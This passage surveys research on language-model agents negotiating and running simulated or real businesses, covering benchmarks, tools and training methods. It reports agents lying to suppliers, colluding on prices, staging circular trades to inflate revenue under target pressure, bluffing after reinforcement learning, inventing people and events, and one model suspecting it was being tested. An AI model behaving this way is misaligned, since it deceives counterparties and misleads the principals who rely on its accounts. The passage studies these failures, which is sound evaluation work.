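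These agents knew who was obstructing them but failed to work out what the obstruction meant for their own vote. This looks like a general reasoning limit, and they did not yield out of politeness. Their instructions contributed by telling hard bargainers to hold out, which was reasonable while many rounds remained. Some agents also rejected acceptable packages because they distrusted the proposer, although the terms would have been worth the same from anyone.

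A more accommodating negotiator can reach agreement despite this saboteur without identifying it. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached agreement in 94.5% of games with no trust scores and almost never accepted less than its minimum. GPT-5.4 mini reached agreement in 95.5%, but about 15% of its agreements gave some party less than its minimum. Sarker and colleagues concentrated on Gemini and Grok because those models had more room to improve, so the gap they measured may be small or absent in other models. An experiment that reminded Grok's hard bargainers that two refusals block a package, but gave them no trust scores, would show how much of the loss came from miscounting votes.

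## Running a simulated or real business for months

An agent that traded used machines for months would have more to track than in a single negotiation, including its stock, its cash and the orders on the way. It would also have to follow a plan long enough for it to work, and drop the plan once the reasons for it no longer held. Mistakes build on each other. An agent that wrongly believes a machine is in its warehouse may sell it, miss the delivery date and owe a refund, though each step made sense given the first mistake. Such agents fail in roughly four ways: they hold wrong beliefs about their own state, abandon plans, calculate badly or misbehave.

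### When to reconsider a plan

Bratman and colleagues left the designer to decide how readily an agent should reconsider its plans. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested this choice in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. Their simulated agent moved around a grid where holes appeared, and scored by reaching them before they vanished. A bold agent finished its current plan before considering another, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step. Deliberation took time, so bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, but cautious agents did better when it changed quickly because they stopped chasing holes that had vanished.

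The best policy therefore depends on how fast the world changes and how much it costs to think again. In a shop, this differs between decisions, because a good supplier may stay good for months while stock levels change every day. For a language model, the cost of thinking is mostly the API fee, the developer's charge for using the model, but acting on every change of mind can cost much more.

### A year with one vending machine

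Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (February 2025) was an early test of whether language models could keep a business going. Each model ran one simulated vending machine. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that collapsed, often after a mistake about an order. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, and tried to stock products it did not have. It later declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI.

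The collapses did not tend to happen when the context window was full. This is some evidence against the suggestion that a full window caused the giveaways at the newsroom shop, though the two setups differed.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor, gives an agent $500 to run a vending machine business for one simulated year. The agent looks for suppliers online, bargains with them by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets prices. Suppliers may quote unreasonable prices, switch the goods or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent is scored only on its bank balance at the end of the year. The table gives average balances from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

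| Model | Developer | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

The best score has risen by about $822 a month. According to Andon Labs, the leading models use their tools at a steady rate all year and find goods at good prices by bargaining or changing supplier. So the collapses of 2025 no longer seem to hold the leaders back. Newer models do not always do better, though. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, although the gap is within the margin of error on Opus 5's score.

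A simulated year costs $810 in API fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead from about $1,090 to about $380.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page compares these scores with Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, and concludes that the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of the estimate. However, Andon Labs calculated the estimate from about $206 a day for 302 days rather than testing people, so it shows that there is room for improvement but not how well a person would do.

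One model may also have done worse because it realised that it was being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises Andon Labs' findings on Claude Fable 5.2, which came 12th. The model remembered details from the paper about the test, and it suspected a setup when a supplier closed or a customer complained. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicion was partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers, but the report does not establish that suspicion caused the small orders.

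### Twenty machines and a simple rule

An agent running one vending machine can do well mainly by finding a cheap supplier. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes logistics the main problem. One agent runs 20 machines in factories, offices, housing and other places for 180 simulated days. It starts with 40,000 yuan and can choose from 1,372 products. The simulated customers follow patterns in sales records from a real vending company.

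Orders take about three days to reach a shared warehouse, and products can't be sold until someone takes them to a machine. The agent pays 35 yuan for each machine visited each day. It also pays rent on every machine and on every unit in the warehouse, and products expire after 30 or 90 days. Visiting all 20 machines once a week would cost about 18,000 yuan over the period, compared with about 90,000 for visits every working day.

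Fuller shelves bring more sales, but by less and less. Leaving aside random variation, the expected number of purchases from a machine in a day is

U × W / (U + W),

where W is the total attraction of the products on its shelves and U is the weight customers give to buying nothing. If W equals U, doubling the attraction raises sales by only a third. If each sale earns 2 yuan, a visit has to bring 18 extra sales to cover its fee.

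Shi and colleagues compared five models with a program that followed standard inventory rules. For perishable goods, these rules weigh the profit m lost on a missed sale against the loss c on an unsold item. The best stock level meets demand with probability m/(m + c). If a drink earns 3 yuan when it sells and loses 1 when it doesn't, the shop should stock enough to meet demand three times out of four. The program estimated demand from the past 30 days and restocked each site weekly, using only information that the agents could also see.

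| Agent | Final net assets (yuan) | Stock wasted | Shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 | 0.60% | 89% |
| Rule-based program | 211,000 | 0.17% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 | 0.27% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 | 1.85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 | 0.16% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 | 0.60% | 42% |

Each model ran the business three times. All three GPT-6.1 Sol runs beat the program, and none of the other models' 12 runs did, although every run made money. Three runs per model in one simulated world is a small sample, but most of the gaps between the models and the program are large.

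The models lost money in different ways. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but its machines stood empty on a quarter of all site-days, sometimes while suitable products sat in the warehouse. DeepSeek kept its machines stocked, and its gross profit rose between the early and late months, but higher warehouse and visit costs used up most of the gain. It once revisited a campus machine that had earned 5.14 yuan since the day before, and paid 35 yuan to add four items. DeepSeek resembles Kinny and Georgeff's cautious agent, except that its extra costs came from acting on each small change rather than from thinking about it.

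Even GPT-6.1 Sol set prices poorly. Better prices on the same stock would have raised its expected profit by about 30 yuan per machine per day. That adds up to roughly 109,000 yuan over the whole period, but the total is only a rough guide because better prices would also have changed what remained in stock.

AutoVend has no counterpart with its own interests, so these losses come from general reasoning limits. The losses also seem avoidable, because a fairly simple program did better with the same information.

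### Six firms in a coffee market

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) adds other firms. Two farmers, two roasters and two retailers trade with one another for 90 simulated days, and each agent tries to maximise its own firm's net income. Roasted coffee lasts only 21 days, customers may pay invoices late, and a firm that runs out of cash leaves the market. Every command that interacts with the simulation takes 30 minutes of a ten-hour day, so checking on the business uses up time.

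The model under test ran one roaster, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Roaster | Net income | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | 29% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | 28% |
| Rule-based program | $3,163 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | 23% |
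| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% |

The two leaders are too close to rank, but both are far ahead of the rest. The program's income varied from run to run by more than its average, so the ranking of models with incomes close to the program's means little. Sugiura and colleagues estimate, optimistically, that a roaster could have earned about twice as much as the best model.

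Both leaders sold at high prices, but only Sonnet also bought cheaply. On average, it offered farmers 15% less than they asked, compared with 2% to 9% less for the other models, and it paid about $4 a kilogram instead of $5 to $7. Most of this advantage came out of the farmers' income and did not make the market as a whole richer. Sonnet was bargaining with copies of itself in these runs, which may have affected the result.

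GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that accepted offers above a minimum price, paid invoices when they fell due and listed unsold stock. More than half of the model's commands came from this program. At low reasoning effort, none of the eight models wrote such programs, and six earned less.

A model that does well in one business may do worse in another. Sonnet led in the coffee market, where bargaining mattered a great deal, but came fourth of the five models in AutoVend, where the agent does not bargain. *EcoGym* (2026) reports a similar result from three simulated settings. It measures net worth in a vending business, income in freelance work and daily users on an online platform, and no model led in all three.

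### Mistaken records of stock and orders

Some business failures begin with an agent's false belief about its own position. On day 170 of an AutoVend run, Kimi K3 correctly saw that the warehouse held 4,701 units and tried to restock seven sites without checking how many of each product it had. The system rejected all 49 allocations because the warehouse did not have enough of the products Kimi K3 wanted.

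An agent running a real shop can also invent people and events. In early 2025, the shopkeeper agent Claudius ran a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic reports that for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and then promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after writing in its notes that it had met with Anthropic's security team, though no such meeting had happened. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode.

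In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing errors from an agent's history helps it recover. The agents were filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan. The researchers froze 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value, then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from that point with one of four versions of the history. The wrong value stayed in the grid every time. The table shows how many of the next few unfinished or incorrect entries the new model got right.

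| History | Entries right |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.1% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a note giving the error and the correct value | 65.8% |
| Edited so that the agent appears to have entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The last two histories both contained the correct value, but only the truthful note helped. The edited history may have led the model to treat the entry as finished, but this could explain only part of the loss, because more of it came from other entries than from the edited one. The note also gave the model the correct value, which a real system for tidying histories might not have. In a further test, a note that identified the wrong value without supplying the right one had no clear effect.

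In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues also varied the state of the database. After an agent made a change, they either kept it or undid it, and they separately set the agent's log to report success or failure. The table shows how often the next model completed the whole task.

| Log | Change missing | Change made |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Reports failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

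Accurate logs led to better results than false ones in both cases. When the log wrongly reported that adding a database record had failed, Claude Sonnet 5 added the record again about half the time, compared with 4% when the log correctly reported success. A selling agent that made this mistake might send the same machine to a buyer twice. Differences in the messages' wording may account for part of the effect, since only the failure message stated that no data had changed.

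The researchers created these mismatches on purpose, but they also arise on their own. In the runs that supplied the first experiment, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, but in 393 of them the grid held a wrong value that the agent's own log showed as set. Long-running agents often summarise old history to save space. If a summary omits a failed delivery, the buyer still lacks the machine, but the agent has no reason to send it.

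### Plans dropped too soon or kept too long

Claudius also had trouble keeping to decisions. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when almost all of its customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days, though nothing about the shop had changed to justify this. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

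Some agents in AutoVend had the opposite problem. Between days 136 and 169, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, although some had not sold at all in that period. It ordered 80 more units of one such product when it already had 2,158. GLM-5.3-Flash requested four units of a product for each of four sites when only three units remained. It corrected the mistake that day but made the same four requests five days later. Shi and colleagues present these cases as illustrations and do not estimate how common they are.

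A fixed procedure can make up for an agent's poor memory of its own lessons. In the second phase of the office shop described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Its inventory system also showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic considers the required checks one of its most effective changes. But it also moved to newer models and added other tools, and staff grew tired of asking for discounts, so the shop's accounts don't show how much each of these contributed.

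The chief executive agent, which the newsroom shop also had, helped less. Once Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and, according to Anthropic, shared many of its blind spots.

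### New businesses with real money

Despite the office shop's profits, agents have not shown that they can run businesses unaided. Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its real vending agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. A year later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a reporter's visit to a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

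The newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has agents invent their own businesses and run them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five, with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, losing an average of $89 per business, but made no sales. Claude's businesses made 11 sales and lost about $203 each, while Gemini's made one sale and lost about $256 each.

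An agent that spent nothing would have won, so this ranking mostly reflects caution. Many sound businesses also lose money in their first three days. These models did not find a quick profit, but the results provide little evidence of how the businesses would have done over several months.

### Invented quotes and circular sales

A model that tells a supplier something false may be mistaken or lying, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. By this standard, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench 2. In one run, Opus multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. In another, it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for sodas that cost it $1.35, and the supplier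 matched the false price.

Grok also wrote in its notes that it would not tell suppliers when they had sent a shipment twice. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. These are individual examples and don't show how often models behave this way. Lying does not seem necessary for a high score, since Andon Labs never saw the top model, GPT-6 Astra, lie.

Behavior on the same test can also change from one model version to the next. In a version of the test where several agents compete at one location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but it still lied to suppliers.

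GPT-6 Astra behaved worse in the coffee market when its instructions pressured it to meet a revenue target. In the main runs, no roaster under test even messaged its rival. Sugiura and colleagues then told both roasters that the board would replace them unless they reached $20,000 in revenue within 30 days, more than any model had earned without a target. They also told the roasters that only revenue counted and that how they reached the target was up to them.

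Astra proposed that the two roasters sell each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Each would record $30,000 in revenue, but neither would be better off. Auditors call this a circular trade. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused, saying the revenue would have "no real economic substance".

A second target, $8,000 in net income, required a different trick. Each roaster sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000 and recorded nearly all of that as profit. Each also recorded the coffee it bought as stock worth $12,000, which would count as an expense only when it was used or sold. Payment was not due until after the test ended. One roaster then turned down real orders from shops because filling them would have used up the overpriced coffee. An accounting rule that reduced stock to its market value at the end of the test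 would have cancelled the false profit.

The table shows how many of three runs included an inflated circular trade when Astra ran one roaster and the listed model ran the other.

| Other roaster | Revenue target | Income target, no revaluation | Income target, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

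Target pressure therefore led some agents to inflate their accounts, but only when both firms were willing. Astra ran one of the roasters in every pairing, so the results do not show whether the other models would have started such a scheme.

This is a classic principal-agent problem, much like Schelling's salesman who earns a commission because sales are easy to count. Changing the accounting rule reduced the inflated trades without changing the models, but two Astra agents then began selling each other coffee at the highest price allowed under the new rule. Adding one sentence to the prompt that either warned of an audit or forbade fraud eliminated the inflated trades. The agents then tried to meet their targets legitimately, for example by selling coffee below cost.

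## Explicit belief states, fixed protocols and negotiation training

One sentence in a prompt stopped the inflated coffee trades, but instructions often have less effect. For example, requiring a plan before each offer did not make the car-sale contracts more efficient. Other fixes do part of the agent's work for it. PieArena's scaffolding tracks what the counterpart wants, binding contracts remove the choice of whether to pay, and an automatic checker catches promises the agent has no tool to carry out. Researchers have also moved belief updating into a program, restricted agents to fixed moves, replaced haggling with a set procedure, and retrained the model itself. If replacing one part of an agent improves its results, that part was probably causing some of the loss.

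### A belief kept outside the model

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) delegates belief updates to a short program. Its main test is the tiger problem, a standard puzzle in planning research, in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The player can also give up 1 point to listen, which correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time.

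The language model supplies only the next action. Each turn has five steps:

1. The model names an action, such as listening.
2. The program works out how the action may have changed the hidden state. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, while opening a door puts it behind a random door again.
3. The program receives an observation, such as a growl on the left, and updates the probability of each state by Bayes' rule.
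4. The program writes a new prompt with the updated probabilities, the possible actions and the rewards. It leaves out all earlier moves and observations.
5. The model chooses again, under an instruction to pick the action with the highest expected immediate reward.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to the formula

b′(s′) = Z(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N.

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T is the chance that action a turns s into s′, and Z is the chance of observation o in state s′. The sum runs over all the old states, and N rescales the result.

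After one growl on the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. Opening the right door would earn 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, so listening again, which earns −1, is better. A second growl on the left raises the probability to 0.97, and opening the right door would then earn about 6.7 on average.

When GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was given only the latest reading, it opened a door on its first turn in every episode and chose the safe one in 32 of 40. With the engine, it listened 1.45 more times on average and chose the safe door in 38. Its average score, which counted later points slightly less, rose from −12.00 to 3.06. GPT-4o could evidently act on the odds when given them as numbers, which suggests a weakness in inferring them.

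The size of the gain is uncertain. When Chattopadhayay and Halder reran the same setup for 25 episodes, the engine succeeded in 21 (84%), with an average score of −9.23. On a larger task, in which the agent had to find and attack vulnerable computers on a network, the engine's score was not clearly different from the others.

A version of GPT-4o that wrote down its belief in ordinary words did no better than GPT-4o without a written belief. But its measured belief stayed at 50:50, the value the researchers also recorded when they could not read probabilities in its notes. The researchers ran only two of the six comparison methods listed in the abstract. They did not test step-by-step reasoning, which brought newer models close to the exact Bayesian answer in the protein task.

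### What the tracker must know in advance

The program needs a complete list of hidden states, their starting probabilities, the effect of each action and the chance of each observation in each state. For the machine sale, these inputs include the probability that a seller cuts its price, which is 0.8 for an urgent seller and 0.3 for a patient one. If patient sellers actually cut with probability 0.7, the program would still report an 88% chance of urgency after two cuts, when the correct figure is 57%. It also could not use a remark about a Friday deadline unless someone had estimated how often each type of seller makes such remarks.

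A seller that knows about the tracker could hold its price steady to look patient, which would make the tracker's probabilities wrong. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that with several agents, the belief would also have to cover the other players' strategies. They did not test the engine in bargaining.

Even with a correct belief, the model must still choose an action. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the model and the engine together act on the belief alone, but acknowledge that this does not make the model's choices optimal. The instruction to maximise immediate reward works for the tiger problem but could be costly in a negotiation. A buyer following it might accept 95 for the machine because refusing again would earn nothing that turn. In TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini each recovered less than half of the lost value even with the correct belief about the counterpart's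 type.

### Moves that a program can check

Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different firms find one another, hand over tasks and exchange messages, but it does not specify what makes an offer valid. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) adds negotiation rules to the protocol's message format. In bargaining, an agent can make an offer, accept a particular offer, or leave and give a reason. Every offer includes its turn, a share of each item and a fixed deadline.

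A program between the agents checks each message before passing it on. It can send back an offer that misses the deadline or allocates more than is available. If an offer is worse for the sender than the sender's previous one, the program delivers it but flags it as a possible mistake. It cannot detect a misleading argument in a correctly formatted message.

In the bargaining test, two agents divided 100 units each of A and B. One agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred item yields the maximum combined score of 400 points, while splitting both items evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. The table shows results for two small models from Meta, with 30 negotiations per row.

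| Model | Format | Agreements | Share of maximum in agreements | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90.0% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed moves | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed moves, checked | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed moves | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed moves, checked | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

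Recorded agreements rose partly because they became easier to detect. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three free conversations that their software had counted as failures for Llama 3.1. Two had ended in agreement but lacked the exact wording the software required. In the third, an agent had accepted its own counteroffer.

Fixed moves did much less to help the agents find good trades. Even at its best, Llama 4 Scout gained only about a third of the 100 points available beyond an even split. The format prevents muddled agreements, but an agent still has to realise that it should trade A for B.

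Albayaydh and Zhao also tested a sealed auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value an item at 90, 65 and 40. If they all bid their true values, the first bidder wins and pays 65. If the first bidder bid 75 instead, the price would still be 65, and a bid of 60 would lose the item. Bidding one's true value is therefore the best strategy whatever the others do.

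The right bidder won all 30 auctions with each model. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was the correct 90 every time, but Llama 3.1's ranged from 75 to 100 and was correct only once. A bid of 100 could have cost the agent money if another bidder had offered 95. The checker could not have caught this error because it had no information about what the item was worth to the bidder.

In a third task, three agents had to agree on who would do five jobs, and they succeeded only once in 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect the task was too hard for the small model. They had also mistakenly given agents the strict format in conversations that were meant to be free, so the result does not show whether structure helps.

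### Procedures that replace haggling

A matching mechanism replaces negotiation with a fixed procedure that pairs participants based on how they rank their options. In deferred acceptance, each job seeker applies to their first choice, and each company provisionally keeps its favourite applicant and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants then apply to their next choice, and this repeats until there are no more rejections. If the rankings are honest, the result is stable, meaning that no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. A job seeker can never gain by submitting a false ranking.

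Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested whether such properties hold for GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents on one side had to match with five on the other, and everyone knew everyone's preferences. Deferred acceptance produced a stable result in at least 86% of runs in every setting. When the agents negotiated freely with partners assigned at random each round, the result was stable in at most 60% of runs in any setting. Free negotiation produced stable results more often when agents could choose whom to approach, and in a few settings it almost always did.

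In comparable settings, the models submitted honest rankings under deferred acceptance about 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people in an earlier experiment. The models were honest 99% to 100% of the time when participants took turns choosing in a random order. Under the Boston mechanism, which makes each acceptance final immediately and can reward false rankings, the models often misreported their preferences and often gained by doing so.

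Top trading cycles, in which participants swap places where they have priority, worked less well than theory predicts. Honest ranking is the best strategy there too, but Gemini's rate of honest ranking was usually only 70% to 90%. In some job-market settings, fewer than half the runs gave an efficient result, meaning that no job seeker's match could be improved without worsening another's. Gemini ranked honestly more often, on average, when the same problem was presented as school admissions or nursery places, with only the names changed.

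These results indicate that removing the incentive to lie makes agents more honest, as the classical theory predicts, but that agents also have to understand the procedure. Hoshino and colleagues found that agents sometimes named the mechanism and its best strategy without being told either, so they may have been recalling textbooks. Designers of a marketplace with a new procedure could not rely on such recall. The experiment also gave every agent its exact preferences. An agent that misunderstood its principal's taste, like those in the book exchange, could honestly submit the wrong ranking.

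### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

Training changes how the model itself chooses its moves. Bergemann and colleagues wanted to stop models from accepting deals worse than their own limit and from staying in talks when no deal could benefit both sides. They first needed a way to identify binding offers. In free conversation, "80" could be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market, so a program can't reliably calculate what each side gained. The separate offer tool from their tournament removed this ambiguity, so software could score every negotiation for use in training.

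Bergemann and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, in two stages. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself. They then bargained against GPT-4.1, with eight attempts at each negotiation, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score instead of from examples. The score was

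0.5 × readable tool calls + 0.5 × working tool calls + 0.5 × consistency + share of surplus.

Consistency meant not accepting or proposing terms worse than those already rejected. The agent earned 0 for surplus if the negotiation failed or the deal broke its own limit. The table shows some of the results, including tests against o3-mini, which neither training stage used.

| Measure | Counterpart | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
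|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer's share of surplus in completed deals | GPT-4.1 | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| | o3-mini | 11.2% | 36.1% | 11.6% |
| Feasible deals closed by the 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |
| Sales below the 8B seller's limit when no deal was feasible | GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| | o3-mini | 4.0% | 0.25% | 6.5% |

Imitation made the agents firmer, but this did not help all of them. The 8B buyer also closed more deals, so its average share against GPT-4.1, counting failed negotiations as zero, rose from about 12% to 28%. The 14B seller lost so many deals that its average share fell from about 38% to at most 34%.

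The second stage undid most of these changes. The models learned to close deals because closing often earned a surplus reward and walking away never did. A deal that broke the agent's limit scored no worse on surplus than walking away, and the 8B seller went back to accepting such deals. This is a version of the principal-agent problem, in which the developer rewarded something close to, but not quite, what the principal wanted.

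The gains from imitation held against both counterparts, though neither appeared in the imitation transcripts. After reinforcement learning, little improvement remained to transfer.

### A penalty for exceeding the budget

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a score that does distinguish a bad deal from no deal. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer, with an untrained copy as the seller. For a deal at price P, the buyer's reward was

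R = (B − P) / |B − C|,

where B is the buyer's budget and C the seller's cost. Paying 76 for the machine would earn 24/30, or 0.8. No deal earned 0, and any offer above the budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1. On products not used in training, the share of negotiations in which the buyer exceeded its budget fell from 10.35% to 0.10%.

The buyer learned in stages to bargain hard. It first found that low opening offers brought better prices, then opened so low that sellers walked away. It raised its offers to recover those deals, and later lowered them again while arguing for longer. By the end of training, it closed 92% of feasible deals with the seller it had trained against and had an average reward of 0.77, compared with 0.40 for an untrained GPT-5.4 buyer.

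The trained buyer still earned more than a GPT-5.4 buyer when facing a GPT-5.4 seller, which it had not faced in training. Its average reward was 0.41, compared with 0.18 for the GPT-5.4 buyer, but it closed only 75.0% of feasible deals, compared with 91.4%. Its skill transferred to the new seller, but how hard it bargained seems to have been partly specific to the seller it trained with. The buyer's principal would gain on average, but the two sides together would lose more of the available surplus.

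Liu and colleagues describe the buyer's new skill as persuasion. In one example, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and then offered its full budget of $56. After training, it opened at $10, raised its offer to $30 and said it could go no higher, although its budget was still $56. It got the item for $30 by bluffing, which the reward neither required nor discouraged.

### Less honesty and fewer deals

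Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured this side effect by training Qwen3-8B to maximise its own share of the surplus in the split-the-difference game, as buyer, as seller, or in both roles against itself. GPT-5.2 then rated how truthful the agents were about their own limits, on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness).

When the buyer knew both sides' price limits, training it lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus and reduced the buyer's honesty rating by 0.35. Training a seller with the same information raised the price by 35% to 47% of the surplus and reduced the seller's honesty rating by as much as 0.72. With one training method, the average price exceeded what the item was worth to the untrained buyer. The models had trained only on cheap groceries and household goods, but prices shifted in the same direction for more expensive products. Honesty ratings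 from a second judging model also fell.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then removed the written messages and left only the offers. When the trained buyer knew the seller's limit, its price advantage almost disappeared, so the advantage had depended on what it wrote. This does not show that false statements produced the advantage, since the messages also contained ordinary arguments. In the same setting, the trained seller kept its price advantage without messages, but its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%.

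Training one model in both roles moved prices in the seller's favour instead of producing an even split. The agents also closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by up to 14% of the available surplus when only one side knew both limits. A deal was possible in all these games, so each failure to agree wasted value, like the lost trades in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

These results, like Tabacof and Joglekar's, suggest that soft bargaining is partly a learned habit, and they show that the reward has to cover more than profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite a 2022 system by Liao and colleagues that penalised a small bargaining model for statements flagged by a falsehood detector. A developer who sets an agent's limit during training could similarly check what the agent says about that limit, but would find it harder to check a claim about a rival buyer.
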